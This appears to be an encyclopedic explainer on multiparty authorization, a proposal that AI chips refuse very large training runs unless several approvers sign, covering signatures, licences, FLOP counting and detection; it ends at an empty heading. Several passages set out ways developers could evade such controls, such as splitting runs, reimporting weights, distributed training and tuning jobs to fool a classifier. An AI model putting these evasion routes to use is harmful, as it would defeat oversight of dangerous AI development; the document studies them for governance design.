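# Multiparty authorization: requiring several parties to approve very large AI training runs

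## What the proposal is and why anyone wants it

Multiparty authorization is a proposal for controlling how the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems get made. Developers train these systems in data centres full of processors called AI chips. Under the proposal, chip companies would design the chips so that a very large computation could not begin until several independent parties, perhaps a government, a regulator and an outside auditor, had each signed an approval. Nobody has built such a system.

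The usual reference is a page or so in a long policy paper from February 2024 by nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry. There Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a "start switch" that no developer can press alone. Engineers would modify the chips and their software so that processing begins only when "the workload is cryptographically signed by all parties". The same control could cover very large jobs that run a finished model as well as jobs that train a new one. The paper calls the idea speculative and allows that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Readers should take that caveat at face value. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same paper, add that many of its mechanisms have had only cursory study, and that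 a name on the author list does not mean endorsement of everything in it. (Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, whose own training runs such a scheme would govern.)

### Training runs, chips and signatures

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets the weights by making small adjustments to them as it processes large amounts of data. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers that can have fractional parts).

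A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in several laws, would take a single Nvidia H100 chip more than ten thousand years. This estimate uses Sastry and colleagues' figure for the chip's peak speed, 990 trillion operations a second, and their assumption that a real run achieves about 30% of that. Twenty thousand chips would need about six and a half months and would draw over 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Renting them for that long would cost roughly $500 million at the paper's cloud price of about $5.60 an hour per chip.

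That bulk makes chips attractive to regulators. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Few firms make them. As of early 2024, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produced, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors for data centres. Anyone who wanted a lock inside every new AI chip would need to persuade or compel only a handful of companies.

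The approvals would be digital signatures. Each approver holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The approver uses the secret key to compute a short code from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the code fits both the key and the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody holding the secret key signed that exact text, but not that the signer understood it or signed freely, or that the text is true. In particular, a signature on a description of a training run does not prove that the computation matches the description.

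### The argument for it

Sastry and colleagues make their case informally. Roughly, it is that some training runs could produce systems that harm everyone, and that a developer deciding alone may misjudge the harm, or see it and go ahead anyway. Stopping a run beforehand is easier than undoing its results, and requiring several parties to consent takes the decision out of any one developer's hands. Each of these steps depends on an assumption that could be false.

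One argument for the proposal is that a training run could harm everyone by producing a model that helps design a pathogen, writes self-spreading malware or pursues goals its makers never intended. Some of that danger exists before any product launch, because thieves can steal a model and a company can misuse one internally. But a rule about large runs helps only if larger runs are more dangerous, which isn't always true. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took under 10^23 FLOP to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Algorithms also improve, so each year a given level of ability takes less computation. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models of any given year should still come from very large runs, as long as more computation keeps improving ability. The proposal could then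 cover new dangers from those models, but not older ones once smaller runs can reproduce them.

The claim about lone decisions has a theoretical basis. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects the rest. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one person mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

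In symbols, let p be the chance that any one person wrongly judges the harmful action to be good. With N people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. P is then about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The trouble comes entirely from letting the most optimistic estimate decide, since nobody in the model is reckless or selfish. The paper's clearest real example is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia for sport, which many others could have done but hadn't.

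This argument fits AI developers imperfectly. Developers read the same research and hire from the same pool, so their errors are surely not independent, and ten companies may amount to rather fewer than ten separate chances of a mistake. That reduces the risk, but the companies' incentives increase it, because they are not pure altruists. A company collects the profits from a successful model while the public bears much of the risk, which gives the company a reason to go ahead even when its estimate of the harm is accurate.

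Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue the opposite case. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer is that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that a bias towards acting did some good. If so, the objection depends on whether something comparable holds AI developers back today. It is hard to see what that would be when companies are competing to train the next model, so the historical record seems a weaker objection here than it is for whistleblowers or scientists. It still has some force, since a system of approvals could itself hold people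 back.

The unilateralist's curse is an argument against letting anyone act alone, but putting a single authority in charge would cure it too. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a joke rule that lets only the tallest person in the group decide, which performs nearly as well as their more sophisticated methods. One reason to require several approvers is that a single authority can be biased or wrong, and a majority vote is less sensitive to one bad judgement. Another is that a national regulator's authority ends at the border. If every country defers to its own regulator, the same problem recurs between countries, and the most permissive regulator decides for all of them. The case for several signatures is therefore strongest between states, and between parties that don't trust one another.

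Another reason to require approval before training is that acting afterwards may be too late. Governments mostly punish harm after it happens, and Sastry and colleagues accept this as the normal approach, except for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. A trained model is a file that people can copy, steal or post online, and a single copy runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, so a regulator who acts late may be unable to shut it down. But early on, when stopping a run costs little, nobody knows much about what it will produce. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper on institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy, Belfield (2024) concedes that people often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's score on its training objective improves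 with size, but they are much worse at predicting which particular skills will appear. Approvers would be judging a plan, so the value of their consent would depend on how well they could tell a dangerous plan from a safe one.

Requiring several approvals prevents one party from deciding alone only if the approvers are independent and the developer cannot get enough chips that lack the authorization lock. If three approvers all answer to the same minister, that minister can still decide alone. A party that can block a bad run can also block a good one, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this lone veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

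### The nuclear precedent

Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent permissive action links, the code locks on American nuclear weapons, and describe them as requiring several authorized people to unlock a weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines a permissive action link more narrowly, as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. A separate procedure requires at least two vetted and knowledgeable people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Only the President can authorize a weapon's use. The lock therefore enforces one authority's decision against everyone else, rather than requiring consent from several parties who might disagree.

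The origin of the locks is a much closer parallel to the AI proposal. Steven Bellovin's history of them, on a Columbia University page, traces them to American weapons stationed with allies. Inspectors in Germany and Turkey had found allied aircraft on the runway, loaded with working nuclear bombs and with foreign pilots in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. With a code lock, the ally had the plane and Washington had the code, so neither could use the bomb alone. Some early mechanical locks let two people each hold half the combination. The history is also a warning, because the US military resisted the locks for years, and at missile silos inside the United States the secret code was set to 00000000.

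The analogy with nuclear warheads is limited. A warhead has one use and should stay locked for almost its whole life. A data centre runs all day for many customers, and chips that could train a dangerous model on Monday might be answering chatbot questions on Tuesday. A lock on AI chips would therefore have to identify which jobs need a code and leave the others alone, as well as check the code, which is all a warhead's lock has to do. It is also harder to predict what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained than to know what a warhead does.

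### What it is not

Several existing or proposed rules sound similar, including licensing by a single regulator. Belfield suggests that governments could require approval before the largest training runs, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. One body would make that decision, and the law would enforce it. Multiparty control, which the same paper discusses separately as "akin to distributing a veto", gives the decision to several bodies and enforces it through the chips.

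*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey (Ansari, 2026), likens the proposal to the "two-person rule" for nuclear launches. The comparison can mislead, because approval by two people inside one company would not be enough. Two employees can catch each other's slips or stop a colleague who has gone rogue, but they work for the same employer, so they are no check on a risk the company itself has decided to take.

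Laws now in force set compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, above which developers must notify regulators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the advanced capabilities that count as a systemic risk. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* adds that the duty also applies once a developer can foresee that a model may qualify, so the notice can arrive before the run is over. Even then, the developer can continue the run without waiting for a reply.

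California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a model and report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but does not require them to get permission to train. Ansari sees a weakness in how the EU and the US have used thresholds: developers supply the compute figures, and neither jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them.

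People also confuse the proposal with methods for finding out afterwards what somebody trained. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the best-known such scheme, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. These methods can expose a forbidden run, whereas multiparty authorization is supposed to keep it from starting. Multiparty authorization would probably need some similar checking as well, because the parties approve only a description of the run, which may not match the run itself.

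### Where the idea stands

In April 2026 Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Multiparty control of training runs received the lowest grade, speculative, which is reserved for concepts with no clear route to implementation. Ansari found no prototype. He based the grade on published work, not on an attempt to build the mechanism, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Even so, nobody seems to have offered evidence for a higher grade. The proposals also differ on how many parties must approve. Sastry et al. and Belfield would require every party to sign, while a later design for sealed chips, known as flexHEG, would issue operating licences with the approval of all or a majority of a chosen set of governments.

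The closest recent work, *Resourced Authority* (2026), applies a similar idea to AI agents already in use rather than to training runs. It presents a mathematical model in which an agent receives computing power only after enough people vote for it. Support has to exceed opposition by a set margin and reach a quorum, and a fixed safety ceiling limits the amount released however popular the agent is.

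Ansari lists four open questions about multiparty control: how to manage the signing keys, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second and a training run takes months, so any significant delay will come from people deciding whether to approve. Key management is a familiar engineering problem, though a serious one at these stakes. Who chooses the signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond are political questions that better chips would not settle.

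## How signed approvals would control the chips

A signature has no effect on a chip unless something in the chip checks for it and can stop the work. Sastry and colleagues didn't design that mechanism. Most of the detailed designs come from work on making smuggled or stolen AI chips useless. They carry over fairly well, but one large gap is that they license chips rather than training runs, which are what the approvers want to license.

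### From a filing to a licence

The developer would first write a description of the planned run, covering details such as the model's design, the data, the number of chips and the total FLOP. Software would then reduce that file to a hash, a short code of fixed length that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Each approver who agrees to the plan would sign the hash. The chips would need only the hash and the signatures, so the developer's plans could stay in the approvers' offices.

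The approval then has to reach the chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a method called offline licensing, in which each chip checks a licence without a network connection. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's ID, the licence's own ID, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. For multiparty authorization, the file would also need the hash of the approved plan and several signatures instead of one. It could reach the chips by any route, even on a storage device that someone carries into the building.

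When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence and runs four checks. The chip ID in the licence must match its own. The licence ID must be higher than any it has used before, so that an owner can't reuse a licence. The allowance must be a sensible number. And the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. If all four checks pass, the chip records the licence ID, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter falls with every tick, and at zero the chip halts until it gets another valid licence.

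*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), drawing on a 2024 RAND working paper that Kulp led, also considers a chip that drops to reduced capacity instead of halting completely. This is less disruptive for an owner whose paperwork is late, but enough slowed chips can still be combined into a fast computer.

Petrie's meter measures how long a chip works, not what it works on, so it can't detect a run that departs from the approved plan. Putting the hash in the licence doesn't solve this, because the chip would still need a way to compare the plan with the computation. A chip without a licence also can't do harmless work, because the meter doesn't distinguish it from any other work.

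### Why permission has to expire

Both designs in Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, make the chip stop by default and continue only while new signed permissions arrive. The owner can't forge the signatures, and blocking the permissions would make the chip stop. Leaving the chips on and sending a stop order if something went wrong would be simpler, but the owner could block the order by unplugging a cable. Petrie points out that no "off" signal will reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

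Expiry brings its own problems. An owner might save up licences for the day the approvers stop issuing them, so Petrie's firmware paper suggests that regulators demand signed proof from the chips that they have used the old ones. Chips could also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, such as a broken communications link. The off-switch paper recommends licences that last at least some days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. (A dispute among the approvers could have the same effect as a broken link, and is harder to repair.)

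There is also an objection of principle. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* objects that temporary licences let a chip's maker, or some third party, decide how the buyer may use it. The lock is meant to give outsiders this control, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers that an advantage because governments could still pause the chips after they left the factory. Requiring several signatures means that no single government or company can cut off a customer by refusing to sign, as long as enough others sign. But a buyer who objects to control by one outsider may also object to control by several. The objection would be much weaker if the lock applied only to very large runs.

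### Counting the signatures

A rule that permission needs valid signatures from at least k of n named approvers is called k-of-n approval. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for it. They wrote it to decide whether a device should accept new firmware, but it would work just as well on a training plan. The program receives the file, a list of signatures with a name beside each, a table of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number k. It then does the following:

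1. Compute the hash of the file.
2. Take the next signature. If the name beside it isn't in the table, discard it.
3. If that signer has already supplied a valid signature, discard this one too.
4. Look up the signer's public key and check the signature against the hash. If it is valid, add the name to the list of valid signers.
5. If the list now holds k names, accept the file. Otherwise go back to step 2, and refuse the file if the signatures run out.

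Suppose k is 3 and the authorized signers are A, B, C, D and E. A file arrives with signatures from A, A again, C, F (not an authorized signer), D (garbled) and E. The count goes 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, so the device accepts the file.

The program counts keys, so a ministry that secretly controls two of them counts as two approvers. It also can't distinguish a refusal from a reply that never arrived. Petrie and Aarne note that proving an approver did not sign something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the approver's key. The same file with the same signatures will pass every time, so the signed text has to include something that goes out of date, such as a licence ID or an expiry date.

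A threshold signature can also enforce the same rule. The approvers hold shares of one secret key, and any k of them can together produce a single ordinary signature without anybody assembling the whole key. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature. FROST, a specification published in 2024 as RFC 9591, describes how signers can do this by exchanging two rounds of messages.

Separate signatures are politically easier to accept because everyone can see who approved the run, and each approver can sign when it likes without coordinating with the others. A FROST signature does not reveal which approvers took part, so the approvers would need to keep a separate record of who signed in case anyone later wanted to hold them responsible. But the chip has to do very little to check a FROST signature, which matters if the checking circuit must be tiny.

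### Looking after the keys

If a single regulator issues licences, anyone who steals its secret key can issue them at will. Petrie's firmware paper suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, mainly to defend against such theft. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief needs three keys, which would ideally be kept in different countries in hardware built to protect them. But if three of the five keys are lost with no backup, nobody can issue another licence and every chip eventually stops.

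The manufacturer's signing key is a less obvious weakness. Chips accept firmware signed with this key, and in the firmware design the licence check is itself part of the firmware, so anyone with the key could replace the check with one that always passes. Even if five governments guarded their own keys perfectly, they would still depend on the manufacturer to guard its key. Petrie acknowledges that a thief or a dishonest employee could exploit this. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring k-of-n approval for firmware updates too, which seems close to essential if the approvers don't trust the company or the country it is in.

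Approvers will also need to replace keys if someone steals one or a government leaves the scheme. With separate signatures, the current approvers can sign an update to the table of names and keys, unless the manufacturer has wired the public keys permanently into the chip. Holders of a threshold key can issue new shares to a new group without changing the public key, but they have to trust the old holders to destroy their shares, since k old shares could still produce a valid signature.

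Quantum computers may one day be able to forge the signatures in common use today. An AI chip might stay in service for years, so Petrie and Aarne recommend using quantum-resistant signatures from the start, which rules out FROST.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe any real run. A developer wants to carry out 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and three of five approvers must sign. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes

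5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. Each chip does 5 × 10^21 FLOP. If a licence lasts 30 days, each chip needs five of them, and the last has about five days left when the run ends.

That comes to 500,000 licences, and 1.5 million signatures if the approvers sign each licence separately. Computers could produce the signatures quickly, but no official is going to read the licences. In practice, people would make one decision and a machine holding the key would sign the licences, which makes that machine a tempting target for attackers.

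The length of a licence limits how much training a developer can do after the approvers change their minds. In 30 days this cluster does about 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law starts to apply. If the approvers changed their minds the day after issuing a batch of 30-day licences, the developer could still do nearly that much before the chips stopped. Daily licences would cut the overrun to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the approvers would have to issue 14.5 million of them.

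Breakdowns make it harder to decide how many licences to issue. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3, whose training run on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, this run would have roughly 7,800 interruptions. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence, so if each interruption meant restarting one chip, the approvers would need to issue several thousand spare licences. A developer could then cite breakdowns to justify requesting more licences than the run needs.

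### Approving a run or approving the rules

The approvers could also sign a ruleset, which a device applies to every job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a device, called flexHEG, in which an AI chip and a second processor are sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, monitors what goes in and out, and can block work that breaks the rules. A ruleset might cap the size of any run, or stop training if a model does too well on a test of dangerous abilities. It might also require a licence for any run above a compute threshold, which would amount to multiparty authorization.

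Signing a ruleset saves time because a run that meets the rules can start without waiting for anyone to approve it. But a bad ruleset can do more harm than a bad decision about one run, because it affects every chip until the approvers replace it. An update can even change who approves later updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range.

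An owner could refuse to install a stricter ruleset. To limit this, each licence can specify the oldest ruleset version it will work with. If licences last three months, the owner can delay a new rule by three months at most. Some owners will also want protection from the approvers. For them, the designers propose a baseline ruleset, a restricted set of uses that no later update can remove. But if the baseline has a security flaw, the approvers can't fix it without the owner's cooperation.

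### Where the check could sit

The approval check would be easiest to add to the firmware of existing chips. Nvidia's documents indicate that the H100 already rejects firmware that lacks a valid signature, as well as older versions that the manufacturer has ruled out. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The main weakness is that an attacker with physical access to a chip can sometimes get a false signature accepted by disturbing the chip's voltage during the signature check. Petrie hopes such attacks are too delicate to repeat on thousands of chips, which is plausible if the attacker is a smuggler but less so if it is a government with a laboratory.

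Petrie's off-switch paper proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each new chip, each controlling a minor but necessary operation such as addition. Each block generates a random number, receives a licence valid only for that number, and stops its operation when the licence's allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

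The added circuitry costs little, but it needs a great many licences. Even with only 1,000 blocks per chip, the 100,000 chips in the example would contain 100 million blocks, each needing its own licence. A threshold signature looks attractive because each block would make only one check, though the approvers' machines would have to cooperate on every licence. The main design also fixes the public key in the circuit, so nobody can replace it if someone steals the private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. The blocks can't distinguish between kinds of work, and manufacturers can't add them to chips they have already sold.

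FlexHEG's guarantee processor is the hardest of these options to build, and the only one designed to examine the work itself, including by [counting FLOP across many chips](#).

The enclosure has to keep intruders out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Ideally nobody would open it, but AI chips fail often enough that technicians need access. If the enclosure detects tampering, it has to erase the secret keys, and for multiparty authorization it should also destroy the chip. A seal that only shows evidence of tampering would deter a company that fears being caught, but not a government that has openly decided to break an agreement.

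How well such an enclosure would hold is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. None has been publicly broken, but they are much smaller and cooler than a rack of AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because a method that takes a specialist a week per chip is little use to someone who needs 100,000 chips. Such an enclosure currently seems more likely to hold against companies and smugglers than against a major power.

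Some AI chips already have a related feature called confidential computing, which encrypts a job and can produce signed evidence of the software that ran. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early-access version in April 2025 covered only a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it resisted sophisticated physical tampering. Wider coverage would help check a developer's account of a run, but it would not lock the chips, because the owner could turn the feature off and run something else.

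### How long it would take

Chipmakers have little reason to build any of this unless a government requires it or offers something in return. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a commercial case for it, arguing that export bans on whole countries lose American firms business and that smugglers get round them anyway. If chips needed an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, regulators could cut off particular users and let other sales go ahead. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip and estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years.

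The new chips would then have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for the most advanced training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034. Until then, a developer could avoid the lock by using older chips.

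Retrofitting might be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could have a version ready in two to four years if it fits easily into existing data centres, perhaps by replacing the network card that connects each chip to the others. But an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the chip than remove a built-in one.

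## How the system would recognise a run that needs approval

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices, whether it is training a new model or answering questions with a finished one. In the worked example above, each of the 100,000 chips does 5 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the thresholds in current laws. Only the total across all the chips exceeds them, and no single chip has access to that total. The chips would also need a way to check whether an approved run is following its plan.

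Asking the developer isn't enough, because the developer could misdescribe the run. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that claims to use 80% of its data centre for serving customers and 20% for training, while using all of it for one run. A company could also describe one long run as several unrelated ones. To catch this, engineers have proposed restricting which chips can work together, keeping a count that travels with the data, and inspecting records afterwards.

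### Approving the cluster

Chips in a large training run have to exchange data, so the approvers could control the exchange instead of judging the work. Petrie and Aarne call their method encrypted cluster formation. It relies on flexHEG's guarantee processors and goes as follows:

1. The developer declares which chips will send data to which others, identifying each by its device ID.
2. Each guarantee processor sends an outside authority a request to communicate with the partners on its list.
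3. If the authority agrees, it returns a signed certificate and the partners' public keys.
4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key to encrypt everything its chip sends. It then encrypts that key for each approved partner and sends it to them.
5. The partners recover the session key and use it to read the incoming data.

A chip that isn't on the list receives only gibberish. For multiparty authorization, the certificate could require signatures from k of n approvers.

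The encryption is fairly cheap. NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring Nvidia chips, carries up to 900 billion bytes a second on an H100, and encrypting each byte takes roughly 75 operations. The chip can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the share it would need is

900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%.

Encrypting the slower link to the rest of the data centre would take about 0.5%. The main weakness is that an attacker who breaks into one guarantee processor gets the session keys of every chip that sends data to it.

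The RAND working paper that Kulp led describes a similar idea called a "fixed set", which limits a chip's networking to a particular group of other chips. Either method limits the size of a run. At the speed in the worked example, about 8,000 chips would need a year to do 10^26 FLOP, so approvers could allow much smaller clusters without much thought. Large clusters are harder to judge, because 100,000 chips that are allowed to communicate so that they can run chatbots can also train a model.

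### Counting across chips

Petrie and Aarne also describe a way to count the FLOP behind any piece of data, however many chips contributed to it. Attaching a single running total to each message would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it records 5,000, but the true figure is 3,000 because B's total already included A's work. Chips in a training run exchange results repeatedly, so the error would soon be enormous.

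The solution is for each chip to keep a separate entry for each source. Chip B sends back "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". For each source, chip A keeps the higher of its own figure and the one it received, then adds up the entries to get 3,000. Every chip starts by switching off for long enough to erase its memory, so that no earlier work remains there, and then takes a new session ID with a count of zero. An entry needs 16 bytes for the ID and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes roughly 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically send one another.

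This method can separate most everyday work from large training runs without identifying either. A group of 72 chips that run a chatbot together and exchange data only among themselves would take about 110 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while the 100,000 chips in the worked example would take 29 days. However, the chatbot's weights could arrive with a log of their own training, so the rules would have to let an approved model run without fresh permission. The log may also miss some work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. If a chip generates failed attempts and sends nothing on, its work won't appear in any other chip's log.

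The bigger gap is data from outside the system, because a developer could copy half-trained weights out and bring them back as new data with no history. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it, and vouch for its hash, or the chips could reject outside data until its hash had been on record for some minimum time, such as three months. Small amounts could enter without either check, provided the log recorded the running total.

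### Matching the run to the plan

A count gives the size of a run, but the approvers also want to know that it is the run they approved. The developer could list every operation in advance, and the approvers could sign a hash of that list. The guarantee processors could then check the work against the list, repeating a random portion of the calculations to make sure the results were genuine.

Some models don't have a fixed list of operations. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, routes each piece of text to particular parts of the model as it runs. Chips could instead log operations as they happen, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would produce about 10 KB a second per chip. For the 145-day run in the worked example, the logs would total about 12.5 million gigabytes, so the chips would have to check them in pieces and pass on summaries. Petrie and Aarne consider automatic checking of such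 logs the most valuable thing a large project could develop, but say it needs significant research first. For now, verifying the size of a run looks easier than verifying what it contains.

A cruder test looks for physical signs of training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of workshop papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes software that uses measurements such as memory use and power consumption to detect training without reading the data on the chip. It could reveal that a cluster supposedly running a chatbot was training a model. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer who doesn't mind being caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until a classifier failed to flag it.

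### Checking afterwards

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, each chip occasionally saves a hash of the weights it is working on. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the full snapshots of the weights, along with the code and data that produced them. They check that the snapshots match the hashes and that the declared training leads from one snapshot to the next.

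The sample can be small. If one chip in twenty took part in an undeclared run, 60 chips chosen at random would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Checking the sample could still take skilled engineers a long time, especially when each company designs its models differently.

This method detects violations but does not prevent them, so it is more useful when combined with expiring licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each new licence depend on evidence that the chips have followed the rules so far, which would let approvers stop a run partway through.

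### Splitting a run

A developer might try to stay under the threshold by dividing a run into stages. Petrie and Aarne consider chips that halt at 10^26 FLOP and accept outside data only after three months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten stages with nine gaps between them, which means nine restarts and 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne instead calculate ten restarts and at least 30 months. The computation would add nine and a half months on the 100,000-chip cluster, for a total of about three years.

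Few developers would bother to split a run into ten stages over 27 months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year, or about twelvefold over 27 months. A developer who waited that long could get more out of one permitted run than out of ten stages with the old algorithms. The delay therefore works well against splitting, but the same progress weakens a fixed cap, because runs below it can achieve more each year.

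Splitting a run between places is a more serious threat. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods in which separate groups of chips train copies of a model and only occasionally combine the results, which can reduce communication by a factor of up to 500. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, combined its copies only once every 38 minutes. A developer could spread such a run across several cloud companies, none of which would see enough computation to report. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying outside data by a few seconds might be enough to hinder parallel splitting, but that would barely slow a run that combines its copies every 38 minutes. The chips would need the months-long delay or the auditor here too.

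Cloud companies could look for split runs by pooling their records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes adding up a customer's jobs when they run one after another or exchange a lot of data, and sending inspectors if the total is suspicious. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs and that these companies will share information, across borders if necessary. They acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a run barely need to communicate. The method also doesn't cover a developer that owns its chips.

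Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer using ordinary internet connections and groups of chips too small to register under even the strictest proposal. The developer could pass 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. At 10^26, much of the computation would be wasted, and the model would be only about as good as one from a normal run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 10^25 result is more worrying. It is also more reliable, because the simulation extrapolates far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

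Those simulated chips have no authorization lock. If every chip had one, small groups would need licences just as large ones do. So distributed training mainly makes unlocked chips more dangerous, and if manufacturers start adding locks late, there will be many unlocked chips until well into the 2030s.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) is more optimistic. MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed requiring owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It now wants the rule to also cover clusters with more memory than 16 H100s. That would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites. MIRI argues that with technicians visiting tens of thousands of places, somebody would talk. This is persuasive for the largest runs. But without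 the memory rule, Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^25 needs only a few dozen sites, which would be much easier to keep secret.

Rahman concludes that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient, but that registries, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make distributed runs detectable again. Ansari reports Mueller's more pessimistic argument that AI computation is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Rahman's conclusion seems more plausible for very large runs, because they still need many specialized chips. But it also implies that a system of locks would depend on informants and inspectors for years.

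### Whether size still tracks danger

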